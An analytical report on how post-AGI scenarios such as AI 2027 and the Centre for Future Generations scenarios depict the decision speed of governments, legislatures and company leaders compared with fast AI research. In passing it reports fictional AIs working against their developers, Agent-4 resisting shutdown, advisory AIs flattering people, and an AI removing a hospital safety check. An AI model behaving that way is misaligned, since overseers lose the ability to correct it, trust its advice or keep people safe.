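# How post-AGI scenarios depict the decision tempo of governments and companies

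## Decision tempo and how to judge a depiction of it

Many written scenarios of how advanced AI might arrive, and what people would do about it, show the AI working much faster than the people in charge of it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells its story month by month. By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI researcher at about 50 times the speed of human thought, so that "a year passes every week" inside that workforce. In October, some of the company's researchers suspect the AI of working against them and ask a joint committee of company managers and government officials to stop using it. In one of the two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. If three weeks passed between the researchers' first memo and the vote, the AI had about three years of working time while the committee decided.

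A scenario may depict a committee as slow for a good reason, such as that ten people have to hear the evidence and argue about it, which faster computers don't speed up. Or the author may have assumed the committee would be slow because committees usually are. Planners who use the scenario need to know which, because they can check a reason and sometimes remove the cause of the delay. An unexamined assumption isn't evidence that future governments will be either slow or fast.

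### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, in many different fields. The choice of definition affects forecasts. The study cites a 2023 expert survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to put the machines to work, was 2116. It notes that wording alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years. That leaves most of the 69-year gap unexplained, and some of the remainder presumably reflects guesses about how slowly institutions adopt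 new machines.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts at nearly every task. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives a rough calculation of how this could speed up progress. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If AI models keep getting about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power for running them keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI effort matches human effort, the total grows at roughly the AI rate, and Forethought expects a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

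"Speed multiplier" can mean how many times faster than a person an AI thinks, or how many times faster research advances than it would in an all-human laboratory. In *AI 2027*, the AI coders of March 2027 work at 30 times human speed, but the company's research on algorithms goes only 4 times faster, because experiments still need computing time and each extra coder adds less than the one before. By September both figures are about 50, which makes them easy to confuse. The research multiplier covers only better algorithms, to which *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its ordinary pace, so the tenfold research multiplier of June speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

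Subjective time is calendar time multiplied by thinking speed:

1 week × 50 = 50 subjective weeks, or about a year.

This is thinking time and nothing else. An AI that has to wait two days for an experiment waits a hundred subjective days.

Decision tempo is the calendar time an institution takes from noticing a problem to acting on it, and also how often it can decide. Economists who study government spending divide this delay into the time taken to recognise a shock and the time taken to settle on a response, and they treat the wait for the response to take effect as separate. How often an institution can decide matters even when each decision is quick. If a board can settle anything in an afternoon but meets only four times a year, a problem that comes up the morning after a meeting waits three months.

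The tempo gap is the difference in speed between an AI and the body that governs or manages it. Lawyers have an older term, the pacing problem, which the law professor Gary Marchant describes in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology outrunning governance and regulation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best AI systems now improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. If technology moved ten times faster and people didn't, according to Forethought, it would be as though everyone were awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. At fifty times faster, the same calculation gives twenty minutes.

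*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the gap as an inequality,

$$\tau_{\rm AI} < \tau_{\rm response},$$

where the left side is the usual interval between consequential changes in deployed AI and the right side is the time it takes to assess those changes and respond adequately. The same passage has a warning that scenario readers should probably keep in mind throughout: the inequality alone doesn't show that safeguards fail. An existing restriction may already cover the new behaviour, or the company may hold the system back until the controls are ready. The gap hurts when the technology moves out from under the rule. Some current rules, for instance, apply to models above a certain amount of training computation, and developers have since learned to get more out of a model by spending computation when it runs.

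Writers on "social acceleration" such as Sheldon Wolin and Hartmut Rosa hold that democratic politics has fallen out of step with the economy and technology, and so can no longer steer them. The political theorist Michael Saward objects in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'* (2015) that the speed of a process doesn't determine whether governments can steer it. Global warming is slow and governments handle it badly, while private investment moves quickly and states may still regulate it. So a large tempo gap in a scenario is a reason to look more closely at what the institution can do, but doesn't prove that it has lost control.

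### Three clocks

It is easy to read these stories as a race between the laboratory and the government. That merges at least three clocks.

The company's research usually moves fastest. Its management and board move more slowly because people there still have to read results, choose what to build next and answer for it. In *AI 2027*, humans need several days to double-check what the AI does in one day, and by September the scenario compares the AIs' relationship with OpenBrain's staff to OpenBrain's relationship with its own board. A firm can therefore have a serious tempo gap even when no government is involved. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists time as a separate condition of human control, because authority inside the company and independent oversight from outside are both worth little if nobody can use them before the outcome is settled.

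Branches of government work at different speeds, and some are slow by design. Alexander Hamilton, in *The Federalist 70* (1788), argued for a single president because "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" diminish as more people share power. He thought the reverse about legislatures, where "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because quarrels between parties force people to deliberate and restrain the majority. Scheuerman, in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, argues more generally that constitutions gave the executive the job of reacting quickly and gave legislatures and courts the job of taking their time, so high speed upsets the balance between them. The later chapter *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024) traces these assumptions about time to early modern versions of the doctrine. Agencies fall somewhere in between, because they answer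 to the executive but are bound by procedure.

*AI 2027* shows this division. The White House gets its oversight committee by amending its existing contract with the company, while Congress sends out subpoenas in the same month. The conclusion that "the government was too slow" is not very informative unless the reader knows which part of the government was slow.

### What a scenario can be evidence of

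*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by whether their user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. The distinction is useful here because an institution's speed means something different in each case.

*AI 2027* belongs with the first question because its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". It is a dated narrative, a scenario told month by month or year by year, so a reader can work out each actor's speed from the dates. The weakness of the form is that a story can work without giving reasons. Readers can also miscount decisions. Saward points out that a mayor may promise immediate action in public while consulting at length behind the scenes, or do the opposite. Likewise, a summit or an angry hearing in a scenario isn't yet a decision.

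A scenario set describes several possible futures, which lets readers compare them. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. Its two main variables are whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates. Each scenario opens with a list of baseline assumptions. If parliaments kept the same pace in all ten endings, that would suggest the writers never treated that pace as a variable.

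Policy scenarios are written to test a measure or argue for one. Sarma and colleagues want officials to use AI forecasts the way defence planners use contingencies, picking futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for. A planner has good reason to include a slow government in a stress test, however fast she expects the real one to be. In a scenario that works backwards from a target, institutions move as fast as the target requires. Unlike narratives, essays such as Forethought's make causes explicit but often give no dates to check them against.

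A slow legislature in any of these forms is the author's assumption, not evidence that the real one will be slow. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review of how computing researchers use the method, repeats an older verdict that "scenarios are always selective and political". Some assumptions are better informed than others. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a scenario in turns, and comments from more than a hundred readers, but its authors still think the events it sets in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. Agreement between scenarios is also limited evidence, because writers in a small field read each other's work.

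### Four questions

A slow institution in a scenario is a reasoned constraint if the text gives a cause for the slowness that a reader can check. It is an unexamined default if the text neither gives a cause nor lets the reader infer one. An unexamined default may still be accurate, since an author who never thought about Congress can be right about it. This report uses four questions to help tell the two apart, which were written for this comparison and don't come from a published method.

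1. Does the author name a cause?
2. Does the same rule apply to every actor?
3. Does the institution's speed change once it has the AI too?
4. Does it change in a crisis?

An expert who took part in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a multi-round survey about European AI policy, wrote that democracies decide slowly because they have to make sure that all groups in society get a say. This is a good example of a cause because readers can check how long consultation takes. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats a maxim from Larry Downes's 2009 book as the best statement of the problem. The maxim, that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally, sounds like a cause but only restates what needs explaining. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2017) distinguishes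 slowness that is part of democracy's design from slowness caused by its malfunction. An author could reasonably cite either, but the choice matters because a change of majority might end gridlock and would not shorten honest deliberation.

Sometimes the cause of a depicted tempo appears in a footnote or a companion piece. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains that superintelligence could exist in a data centre while the world outside is "otherwise unchanged" because AI research does not need new factories or permits, so it can get far ahead before anything else has to change. This seems a fair reason to depict an unchanged economy, but it is less clearly a reason to depict an unchanged White House.

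Consistency is a harder test for a depiction to pass than it seems. Forethought attributes slow decisions mainly to the speed of human brains and the rigid schedules of institutions. But the speed of human brains also limits company boards, rival laboratories and foreign ministries. An author who slows a parliament on those grounds, but lets a chief executive or a foreign leader reorganise an industry in a month, needs to explain the difference. The author might be able to do so with Hamilton's argument about single decision-makers.

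Asking about the institution's own AI is the easiest way to spot a default. Suppose an agency takes a year to issue a rule, including sixty days that the law reserves for public comment. AI that reads and drafts could eliminate most of the other ten months. The sixty days would remain, which is more than eight subjective years for an AI running at 50 times human speed. A depiction in which the agency takes ten weeks once it has AI is therefore reasoned, but if the agency still takes a year, the depiction should explain why. The comment period is an example of a required human step, a part of a decision that people must perform by law, by custom or because nobody trusts AI with it. How firmly such steps limit decision speed is a separate dispute.

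Sarma and colleagues encountered something similar in their own study. Language models wrote most of the text between October and December 2025, which the researchers say let a small team work faster. Each co-author then checked every reference, and peer review was still under way in February. They also mention an institution that changed its tempo under pressure. The International AI Safety Report is annual, but the January 2025 edition needed two extra updates that autumn because capabilities had advanced too much to wait for the next edition.

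Delegation, which means letting an AI prepare or take a decision that a person or body used to take, could remove human steps from the process. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) imagines AI representatives, with models of what their constituents value, negotiating limits on a corporate AI's plans in real time. The paper leaves open how such representatives would stay legitimate at speeds that rule out human oversight. Forethought is more cautious about how much time AI would save. It expects that AI advisers might help a great deal, but that human thinking speed and schedules would still limit how fast good decisions are made.

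Crises also test a scenario's explanation for why government is slow. In one ending from the Centre for Future Generations, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available model in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows. By the middle of 2028, the United States, the European Union and China have all "hastily" passed matching laws against publishing large models. Lawmakers who can act that quickly were slow before because they lacked a reason to hurry. But a government may also move faster in a crisis because a different body is making the decisions. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* describes how, under time pressure, a handful of politicians in the executive rule by fiat while parliaments and courts are left out. A reader therefore has to check whether the legislature sped up or the executive acted without it.

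Haste can also change the decision. Forethought imagines the Cuban missile crisis at ten times its real speed, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to answer an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a deadline of even twenty-four hours would have led to a quite different and much riskier course.

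## How AI 2027 times its laboratory, its White House and its Congress

The two endings of *AI 2027* share one story until October 2027, when the Oversight Committee votes on whether OpenBrain may keep using its newest AI, Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Most chapters from January 2027 onwards cover a single month, so a decision that begins and ends in one of these took at most a month, but the dates don't show how much less.

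| When | Who decides | What they decide | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | The President | Declines to nationalise OpenBrain and adds security terms to its defence contract; orders cyberattacks after China steals the company's AI | Under a month |
| May 2027 | Defense Department, by contract | Requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models | Two-month deadline, which most staff meet |
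| July 2027 | The President, in effect | Backs OpenBrain when rival companies ask for immediate regulation to slow it | The rivals ask too late |
| August 2027 | The White House | Tightens chip exports and wiretaps OpenBrain staff; plans for taking over rivals' data centres, striking Chinese ones and handling a rogue AI | Under a month |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's leaders | Whether to shelve Agent-4 after the safety team's memo | Several tense meetings, no decision |
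| October 2027 | The White House | Creates the Oversight Committee by amending the contract | Under a month after a newspaper gets the memo |
| October 2027 | Congress | Subpoenas officials, executives and researchers | Under a month after the leak |
| October 2027 | Oversight Committee | Votes 6–4 on Agent-4 | Under a month after its creation |
| After the vote (slowdown) | Congress | Passes relief payments for displaced workers | No date given |
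| November 2027 (slowdown) | The President | Shuts down five rivals' AGI projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain | Under a month, on a plan from August |
| November 2027 (race) | OpenBrain and the committee | Put Agent-5 to work and give it more autonomy | Under a month |
| February to May 2028 (slowdown) | The US and China | Set up special economic zones for robot factories | About three months from announcement to production |
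| Mid-2028 (race) | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Approves new medicines | Faster than ever, yet "excruciatingly slow" |
| July 2028 (slowdown) | The US and China | Agree a treaty on AI | About a month after a summit; replacing the chips takes several more |

### What a month costs

With Agent-4 working at about 50 times human speed, a month of deliberation in Washington gives it about four years to think:

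1 month × 50 = 50 subjective months, or about 4 years.

The race ending has a bigger version of the same sum. In a footnote, the authors suppose that Agent-5 thinks 200 times faster than a person, on average, over the first half of 2028:

6 months × 200 = 1,200 subjective months, or 100 years.

Even a two-month deadline for security clearances amounts to five subjective years for the AI of that spring, which runs at 30 times human speed.

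Those extra years may not all be useful, though. An appendix to *AI 2027* describes a case in which human researchers would run out of improvements after another five or ten years. AI that sped up the research 100-fold would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off. A committee that took two months to decide would miss all of that progress, and waiting six months would make it miss hardly any more. How much progress a committee misses with each extra month therefore depends on where the limits lie, which nobody knows.

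In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain's research also slows, while Washington works no faster than before. After the vote, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4, which by then could speed up AI research 70-fold, with Safer-1, which barely reaches 20-fold. A month's delay in Washington now equals 20 months of research at the old human pace, down from 70. But by February 2028, a successor called Safer-3 speeds up research 200-fold.

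### A White House that is slow to believe and quick to act

OpenBrain shows its AI to the National Security Council and the Defense Department in February 2027. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is under way. A staffer writes a memo with options up to full nationalisation, and the President, who listens to advisers from the technology industry, holds off on major action. In May, the President and his advisers agree that AGI is probably close but disagree about what follows from it. The intelligence explosion does not become real to them until August.

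The government takes six months to recognise the problem, then responds within weeks. The President retaliates for the Chinese theft in the month it happens, and the Oversight Committee is in place by the end of the month in which the memo leaks.

AI 2027 gives two reasons for the six months: very few officials have access to the best models, and superintelligence sounds like science fiction to most people. Readers can check both against real governments. Neither reason has much to do with how fast officials think or how often they meet, and faster paperwork wouldn't have helped.

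Readers have to infer why the White House responds quickly. It amends a contract it already has, gives orders to its own agencies, and uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. None of these steps needs a vote in Congress. The executive is slower when it has to build something new. In late 2026, when the Defense Department first hires OpenBrain, bureaucracy and procurement rules delay the work. AI 2027 says in a footnote that this form of contract was chosen to be specific, with no confidence that it is right.

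The boldest government action in 2027 is the use of the Defense Production Act in November, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. AI 2027 warns in an August footnote that if the rival chief executives resisted, the result would be a "huge political and legal nightmare". In November they accept token payments and places in the merged company, and they file no lawsuits. The takeover's one-month timing therefore depends on the agreement of everyone with standing to object, and one determined litigant might have made it take much longer.

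### Congress and its footnote

In a footnote to the February chapter, *AI 2027* explains why Congress and the courts can't stop OpenBrain: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." This is the scenario's most direct statement about legislative speed, but slowness is the least supported of the reasons it gives.

The best supported part of AI 2027's account is that Congress is uninformed. In January 2027, 50 government officials know the full abilities of OpenBrain's AI, and AI 2027 lists where they work: 15 in the White House, 10 each in the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, and 5 in the AI Safety Institute. None of them works for Congress. Lawmakers and the public first hear about the system in October, which explains why Congress does not respond to it in the spring.

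Congress acts quickly once it has been informed, issuing subpoenas the same month. In the slowdown ending, it also passes payments for people who have lost their jobs, which AI 2027 compares to the COVID payments. Congress approved the first of those in March 2020, two weeks after the President declared a national emergency, so the precedent also involved fast legislation. The scenario's Congress spends money quickly but doesn't get as far as regulating AI. That may well be realistic, since sending out cheques divides legislators less than restraining an industry does. If so, the obstacle to regulation is disagreement among legislators, which a faster timetable wouldn't resolve.

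The rivals' plea in July also fails for a political reason, since it comes too late, when OpenBrain already has the President's support. Nothing suggests that a bill was stuck in committee.

The charge of slowness comes up again in the slowdown ending, during the presidential campaign in September 2028. The Vice President is running against an opponent who wants Congress to control the AI instead of the unelected Oversight Committee. The Vice President answers that Congress would be "much too slow", and most voters seem satisfied. AI 2027 doesn't endorse this answer. According to its appendix on who ends up in charge, if committee members blew the whistle on a plot against democracy, Congress would probably demand control of the AI and might get it.

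The election calendar is one human timetable that never changes. The primaries take place in March 2028 and the presidential election in November, while almost a million AI researchers work at 40 times human speed. The law fixes those dates, so this is one slow process that AI 2027 doesn't need to explain.

### Medicines and special zones

By mid-2028 in the race ending, new medicines arrive every week, and the FDA approves them faster than ever but still far too slowly for the narrator. AI 2027 doesn't explain what slows the agency. Clinical trials are the obvious candidate, because a side effect that takes a year to appear can't be observed sooner, whoever designed the drug. A shortage of reviewers ought to have disappeared, since copies of Agent-5 already work in government by then. In the slowdown ending, the FDA has superintelligent "bureaucrats" by October 2028, and the narrator praises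 its speed without complaint. It is unclear whether the two endings assume different bottlenecks or only differ in tone.

AI 2027 is more cautious about how quickly robots can be built. AI designs them at superhuman speed, but somebody still has to buy equipment, convert car factories and move parts. The scenario guesses that superintelligent managers could convert an economy about five times faster than governments did in the Second World War. An appendix gives the reasoning and warns that this guess is very uncertain.

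In both endings of *AI 2027*, the United States and China open special economic zones where the usual red tape doesn't apply. American rules on land, labour and pollution come from Congress, federal agencies, states and cities, but the scenario doesn't identify who waives them or under what power. It also doesn't explain why this takes only about three months in the slowdown ending, when it depicts Congress as too slow to matter.

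### OpenBrain's staff and its board

The company's own researchers fall behind before the government does. In June 2027 they wake up each day to another week's worth of progress, and they work in shifts around the clock to keep up. When one of them has an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and it didn't work. AI 2027 estimates that research at this stage would still slow by half without the human researchers. By September they can barely follow the work, and AI 2027 likens them to the company's board.

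The comparison works because readers already know what boards are like. A board meets occasionally, hears a summary from people who know far more than it does, and formally makes the final decision. But OpenBrain's board never decides anything in either ending, and nobody in the story suggests that it meet every day, as a board could in an emergency. AI 2027 takes the remoteness of boards for granted and uses it to explain a stranger situation, so the passage is evidence of how AI 2027 views boards, not of how a board would behave during an intelligence explosion.

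AI 2027 gives better support for the slowness of the staff, and the time needed to check the AI's work is only one reason for it. In the slowdown ending, AIs do nearly all the intellectual labour of making the next model safe, but an appendix explains that people don't fully trust the AIs and so still have to read and debate the reports. This implies that the human step could end once people fully trust the AIs.

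Another appendix describes how that trust grows. Over the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's managers start taking strategic advice from Agent-3. They are sceptical at first, but less so as it builds a track record on short-term decisions. It helps less with decisions whose results are hard to judge, because it tends to tell people what they want to hear.

OpenBrain's leaders can be indecisive too. In September, the safety team asks for a halt. The leaders are interested but hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind. For AIs thinking at 50 times human speed, two months is about eight subjective years. The leaders use up part of that lead in meetings that end without a decision. A legislature with the same doubts and the same rival might have been no slower to decide.

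### The research behind the timing

*AI 2027* links to five research supplements, which cover when AI will automate coding, how fast it will improve after that, how much computing power companies will have, how well they will protect their models, and what goals the AIs might develop, but none covers how fast government acts.

AI 2027 uses a much more detailed method to date its advances in AI than to date its government's actions. For each step from one kind of AI to the next, it estimates how long human researchers would need, then how much AI help would shorten that time, and gives a range of outcomes. It could have timed the government in a similar way, by looking up how long past contract amendments, emergency spending bills and Defense Production Act orders took and asking which parts AI could shorten. Readers who doubt the 50-fold figure can dispute the forecast behind it, but they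 have only the story and a few footnotes for the October committee.

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, draws eight lessons from it in a separate summary. For three of them, it refers readers to its forecasts for the reasoning. It cites no forecast for its lesson about government, that a small group of executives and officials will make the pivotal decisions with little oversight. It bases that lesson on secrecy, arguing that the public is already months behind what companies have internally and that a few months will mean much more once AI does the research.

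The government side of AI 2027 still shows care. The authors interviewed experts and ran wargames, and their list of who knows what in January 2027 is more exact than most political fiction. But they didn't publish their reasoning about institutions in a form that others could test.

### The four questions

AI 2027 gives causes for the pace of some institutions but not others. OpenBrain's staff are slow because checking takes time and trust has to be earned. The White House is slow to react because few people have seen the evidence and fewer believe it. For Congress, the scenario lists four causes in one line, and a reader can check two or three of them. It gives no cause for the board or the FDA, though readers can supply their own for the FDA.

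A scenario should time everyone's decisions by the same rule, and *AI 2027* does this better than might be expected, because it doesn't simply assume that autocracies are fast and democracies slow. After China's leader commits to AI in mid-2026, the country takes about a year to bring its best researchers into one organisation. The American President merges six companies in a month. The Americans have a plan ready by then and face a much clearer emergency, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

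AI 2027's depiction of decision tempo is weakest on AI advice. In the race ending, Cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly from December 2027, and almost everyone with access does so for hours every day. In the slowdown ending, the President consults Safer-3 from February 2028. Its 400,000 copies, each thinking 75 times faster than a person, prepare full reports on the hundred questions he is most likely to ask. Staff work that used to take weeks should therefore take minutes.

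In AI 2027, the executive and the military change. Generals in the race ending put aside their discomfort and take people out of the loop. But Congress works no faster with AI in either ending. By the time the Vice President calls Congress too slow, a superhuman AI has been available to the public for four months, and nobody asks whether members have been using it. AI's effect on diplomacy is also uneven. With AIs steering both sides, America and China reach a treaty in July 2028 in the slowdown ending but not until 2029 in the race ending. Their motives differ between the two endings, so AI advice may not determine the date.

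Crises speed up nearly everyone in AI 2027. The February theft and the October leak each prompt action within the month, mostly by the executive branch. AI 2027 generally gives good reasons for the slowness of the company and the White House. It does the same for Congress until late 2027, when secrecy and division explain the delay. After members of Congress get access to powerful AI, the scenario seems to assume that Congress stays slow without examining why.

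### A more competent government

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the AI Futures Project's January 2026 follow-up to AI 2027, keeps the original's calendar. Steven Veld wrote it, and Kokotajlo and Lifland advised on the plot. The main changes are that OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. There are also several smaller changes, including a US government that reacts "somewhat more competently".

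In the spring of 2027, a rival's AI removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. Within the two months that chapter covers, the White House sends more federal staff into the companies, and Congress passes a law requiring them to hand over their best models to the Department of Energy for security testing. The law comes with $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. Congress had already debated the bill for a long time, so the deaths seem to have won it the votes to pass rather than prompted its drafting.

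The memo about Agent-4 leaks on 10 October. The President orders the two leading AIs to test each other under the Department of Energy's supervision. In a week they run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months just to devise. The results are ambiguous, but the President still has Agent-4 shut down before the end of the month. The government uses AI to speed up the gathering of evidence, which is the slow part of the decision, and leaves the judgement to a person. The original has no equivalent scene in October.

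Veld's explanation for the change is that companies in a close race need customers and investment, so they release powerful AI earlier, and the public sees what it can do. Job losses and the hospital deaths "wake up" society, and the government is ready to act when the memo arrives. This is more consistent with the original scenario than it first appears, because Congress was uninformed in 2027 and legislates once Veld has it informed. Together, the two scenarios suggest that their authors think information affects Congress's speed more than procedure does, though they never say so directly.

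Veld also notes that an AI that defers to people on important decisions has to wait for them and may find some options closed, unlike an AI that ignores law and permission. A conscientious government could therefore fall behind by insisting on its own procedures.

The story moves even faster at the end. Iran attacks an American company's data centre on 4 December, the main powers sign a treaty by the end of the year, and in January they switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Kokotajlo comments that this feels "a bit too fast" and a bit too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the team's wargames. Veld admits to choosing the branch in which the deal holds partly because it was easier to model. After the shutdown, manufacturing slows the world down, because the AIs expect that making enough chips to enforce the treaty automatically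 will take nearly a year.

### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project has since turned to what governments should do. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. It published tentative proposals for American AI regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

Their forecasts have since moved back towards the story's dates. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

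The large change in the forecasts came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given even odds that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would arrive before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027.

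The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. It therefore treats the decisions of governments and companies as outside events that could overturn it. If AI stays five months ahead of the AI 2027 story, the safety team's memo of September 2027 would come in April. In the original story, the White House uses those five months to clear OpenBrain's staff, catch the last Chinese spy and draw up emergency plans. Faster AI research doesn't by itself speed up any of that work.

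## Other published scenarios and the speed they give institutions

Other scenarios differ from *AI 2027* in who is slow. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios in full, year by year, with two endings each. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of 2030 that British officials can test their policies against. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, looks back from an imagined future in which AGI's arrival has gone badly. Its author thinks the most likely version is a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up to a disaster with no single cause.

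The first five rows of the table come from Özcan and colleagues. The column on companies covers leaders in general, because boards hardly appear in any of these texts.

| Scenario | Years | Speed of AI | Executive | Legislature | Company leaders | Cause given for the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2025–2029 | Stalls in late 2026; picks up in 2027 in one ending | Waits, then expands cyber agencies within six months | US, EU and China pass a ban within seven months of a safeguard failing | Take years to fit AI into complex work | Open models are useful until criminals exploit them; firms need security reviews and training |
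| Big AI | 2025–2029 | Research about 50% faster | EU backs down after months of talks | Congress holds hearings; US states hesitate | Three firms act together against new rules | Governments depend on the firms' services |
| Diplomacy | 2025–2032 | 50 times human thinking speed by 2031 in one ending | Nine months to test a model; weeks to react to a crisis | Not shown | Accept a delay when a testing agency asks | Testing takes time; rivals can't verify each other's promises |
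| Arms Race | 2025–2029 | AI writes most software by late 2027 | Months to start a secret project; seconds to strike back in war | Congress holds hearings and learns little | Three laboratories join the state project | Fear of losing a military lead; secrecy |
| Take-off | 2025–2032 | Research at three times its earlier pace in 2027 | Doubtful at first; very quick during a biological attack | No clear policy on lost jobs | Approve AI recommendations by 2030 | Race with China; AI is nearly always right |
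| The five UK scenarios | To 2030, outlook to 2040 | From a slowdown after 2028 to better than experts from 2029 | US and China act; UK left out | UK left out; others not shown | Rarely overrule AI in two of the five | UK policy is for the user to add |
| Hot mess | To some year between 2030 and 2040 | No figure | Panics after an attack and restricts new models | Much slower than the executive to adapt to AI | Keep the best models for research and national security | None stated for the legislature |

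### Quick presidents and absent parliaments

Executive branches in these scenarios mostly move fast once they want something. In Arms Race, the leading American company, FrontierAI, shows the National Security Council a model that has found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The President responds by bringing three laboratories into a secret defence project before the end of 2026. China steals FrontierAI's models the following year, and the US government tightens export controls a month later.

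In Diplomacy, the same two governments see the military value of AI in 2026 but start no such project. Özcan and colleagues attribute this to bureaucratic hurdles, defence departments that don't know what the companies have built, technology that looks unreliable, and a crisis in the Middle East that keeps both governments busy. These are reasonable causes, but bureaucracy doesn't delay anybody for long in Arms Race, where the baseline assumptions include a shared belief that AI could decide which country is militarily superior. Bureaucracy apparently delays half-interested governments more than frightened ones, so it can't fully explain the delay in Diplomacy.

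Congress appears in two of the five scenarios and holds hearings in both. In Arms Race, the American and Chinese projects are an open secret by the time of the hearings, where officials and chief executives defend the American project but disclose very little about it. In Big AI, executives testify about their democratic values while their lobbyists privately explain that strict rules could interrupt services every administration needs.

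In one ending of Big AI, the EU tries to strengthen data protection in late 2027, and the three dominant AI companies warn that they might leave Europe. European firms say that losing the service would eliminate millions of jobs, and after months of negotiation the EU waters down its proposal. The companies give the same warning to American states that want to audit AI for bias, and no state wants to be the one that loses access. This pressure is a good explanation for weak regulation, but it has almost nothing to do with decision tempo, because a parliament that legislated twice as fast would have faced the same threat sooner.

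Company boards appear only in Take-off, when the US government puts officials on them, and no board makes a decision. Chief executives and their staff decide instead, and not always quickly. The Chinese company UnboundAI debates internally for weeks before releasing two powerful models for anyone to download. In Diplomacy, an American president also takes weeks to decide whether to relax limits on AI. Company and government leaders in these stories take about as long as each other over hard choices, which fits the idea that people need time to settle disagreements wherever they work.

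### Rules that take years

The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* is a companion essay to the five scenarios. Its main example of rules falling behind technology is the EU's AI Act, which took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend. The essay cites Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, for the point that national and regional layers of government slow EU lawmaking.

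For the speed of AI, the essay relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year. Multiplied together, this comes to roughly 12 to 15 times a year. If that rate held for the three years it takes to pass a law like the AI Act, the effective computing power behind a new model would grow by a factor of between

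$$12^3 = 1{,}728 \quad\text{and}\quad 15^3 = 3{,}375.$$

The essay describes risks from haste as well as delay. It says the AI Act may be premature, because it could commit institutions to a course that doesn't fit how AI develops. A faster process would not have solved this problem and might have made it worse.

Lawmakers act much faster in the stories than in the essay. In the Plateau ending where criminals exploit an open model, the EU bans the publication of large models within seven months of the safeguards failing, about five times faster than it passed the AI Act. Much of the difference may be because the ban is a simpler law, but Özcan and colleagues don't explain what happened to the layers of government that Draghi complained about. In the same period, the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a supranational police force with emergency powers. That would probably require a change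 to the EU treaties, which every member state has to ratify.

European governments in this ending also have a reason for not acting earlier. Open models let them use AI in public services without handing over sensitive data, and they hope AI will help with the rising cost of health care. When campaigners ask for regulation in late 2027, the governments consider it and refuse, though from outside this looks the same as not having decided yet.

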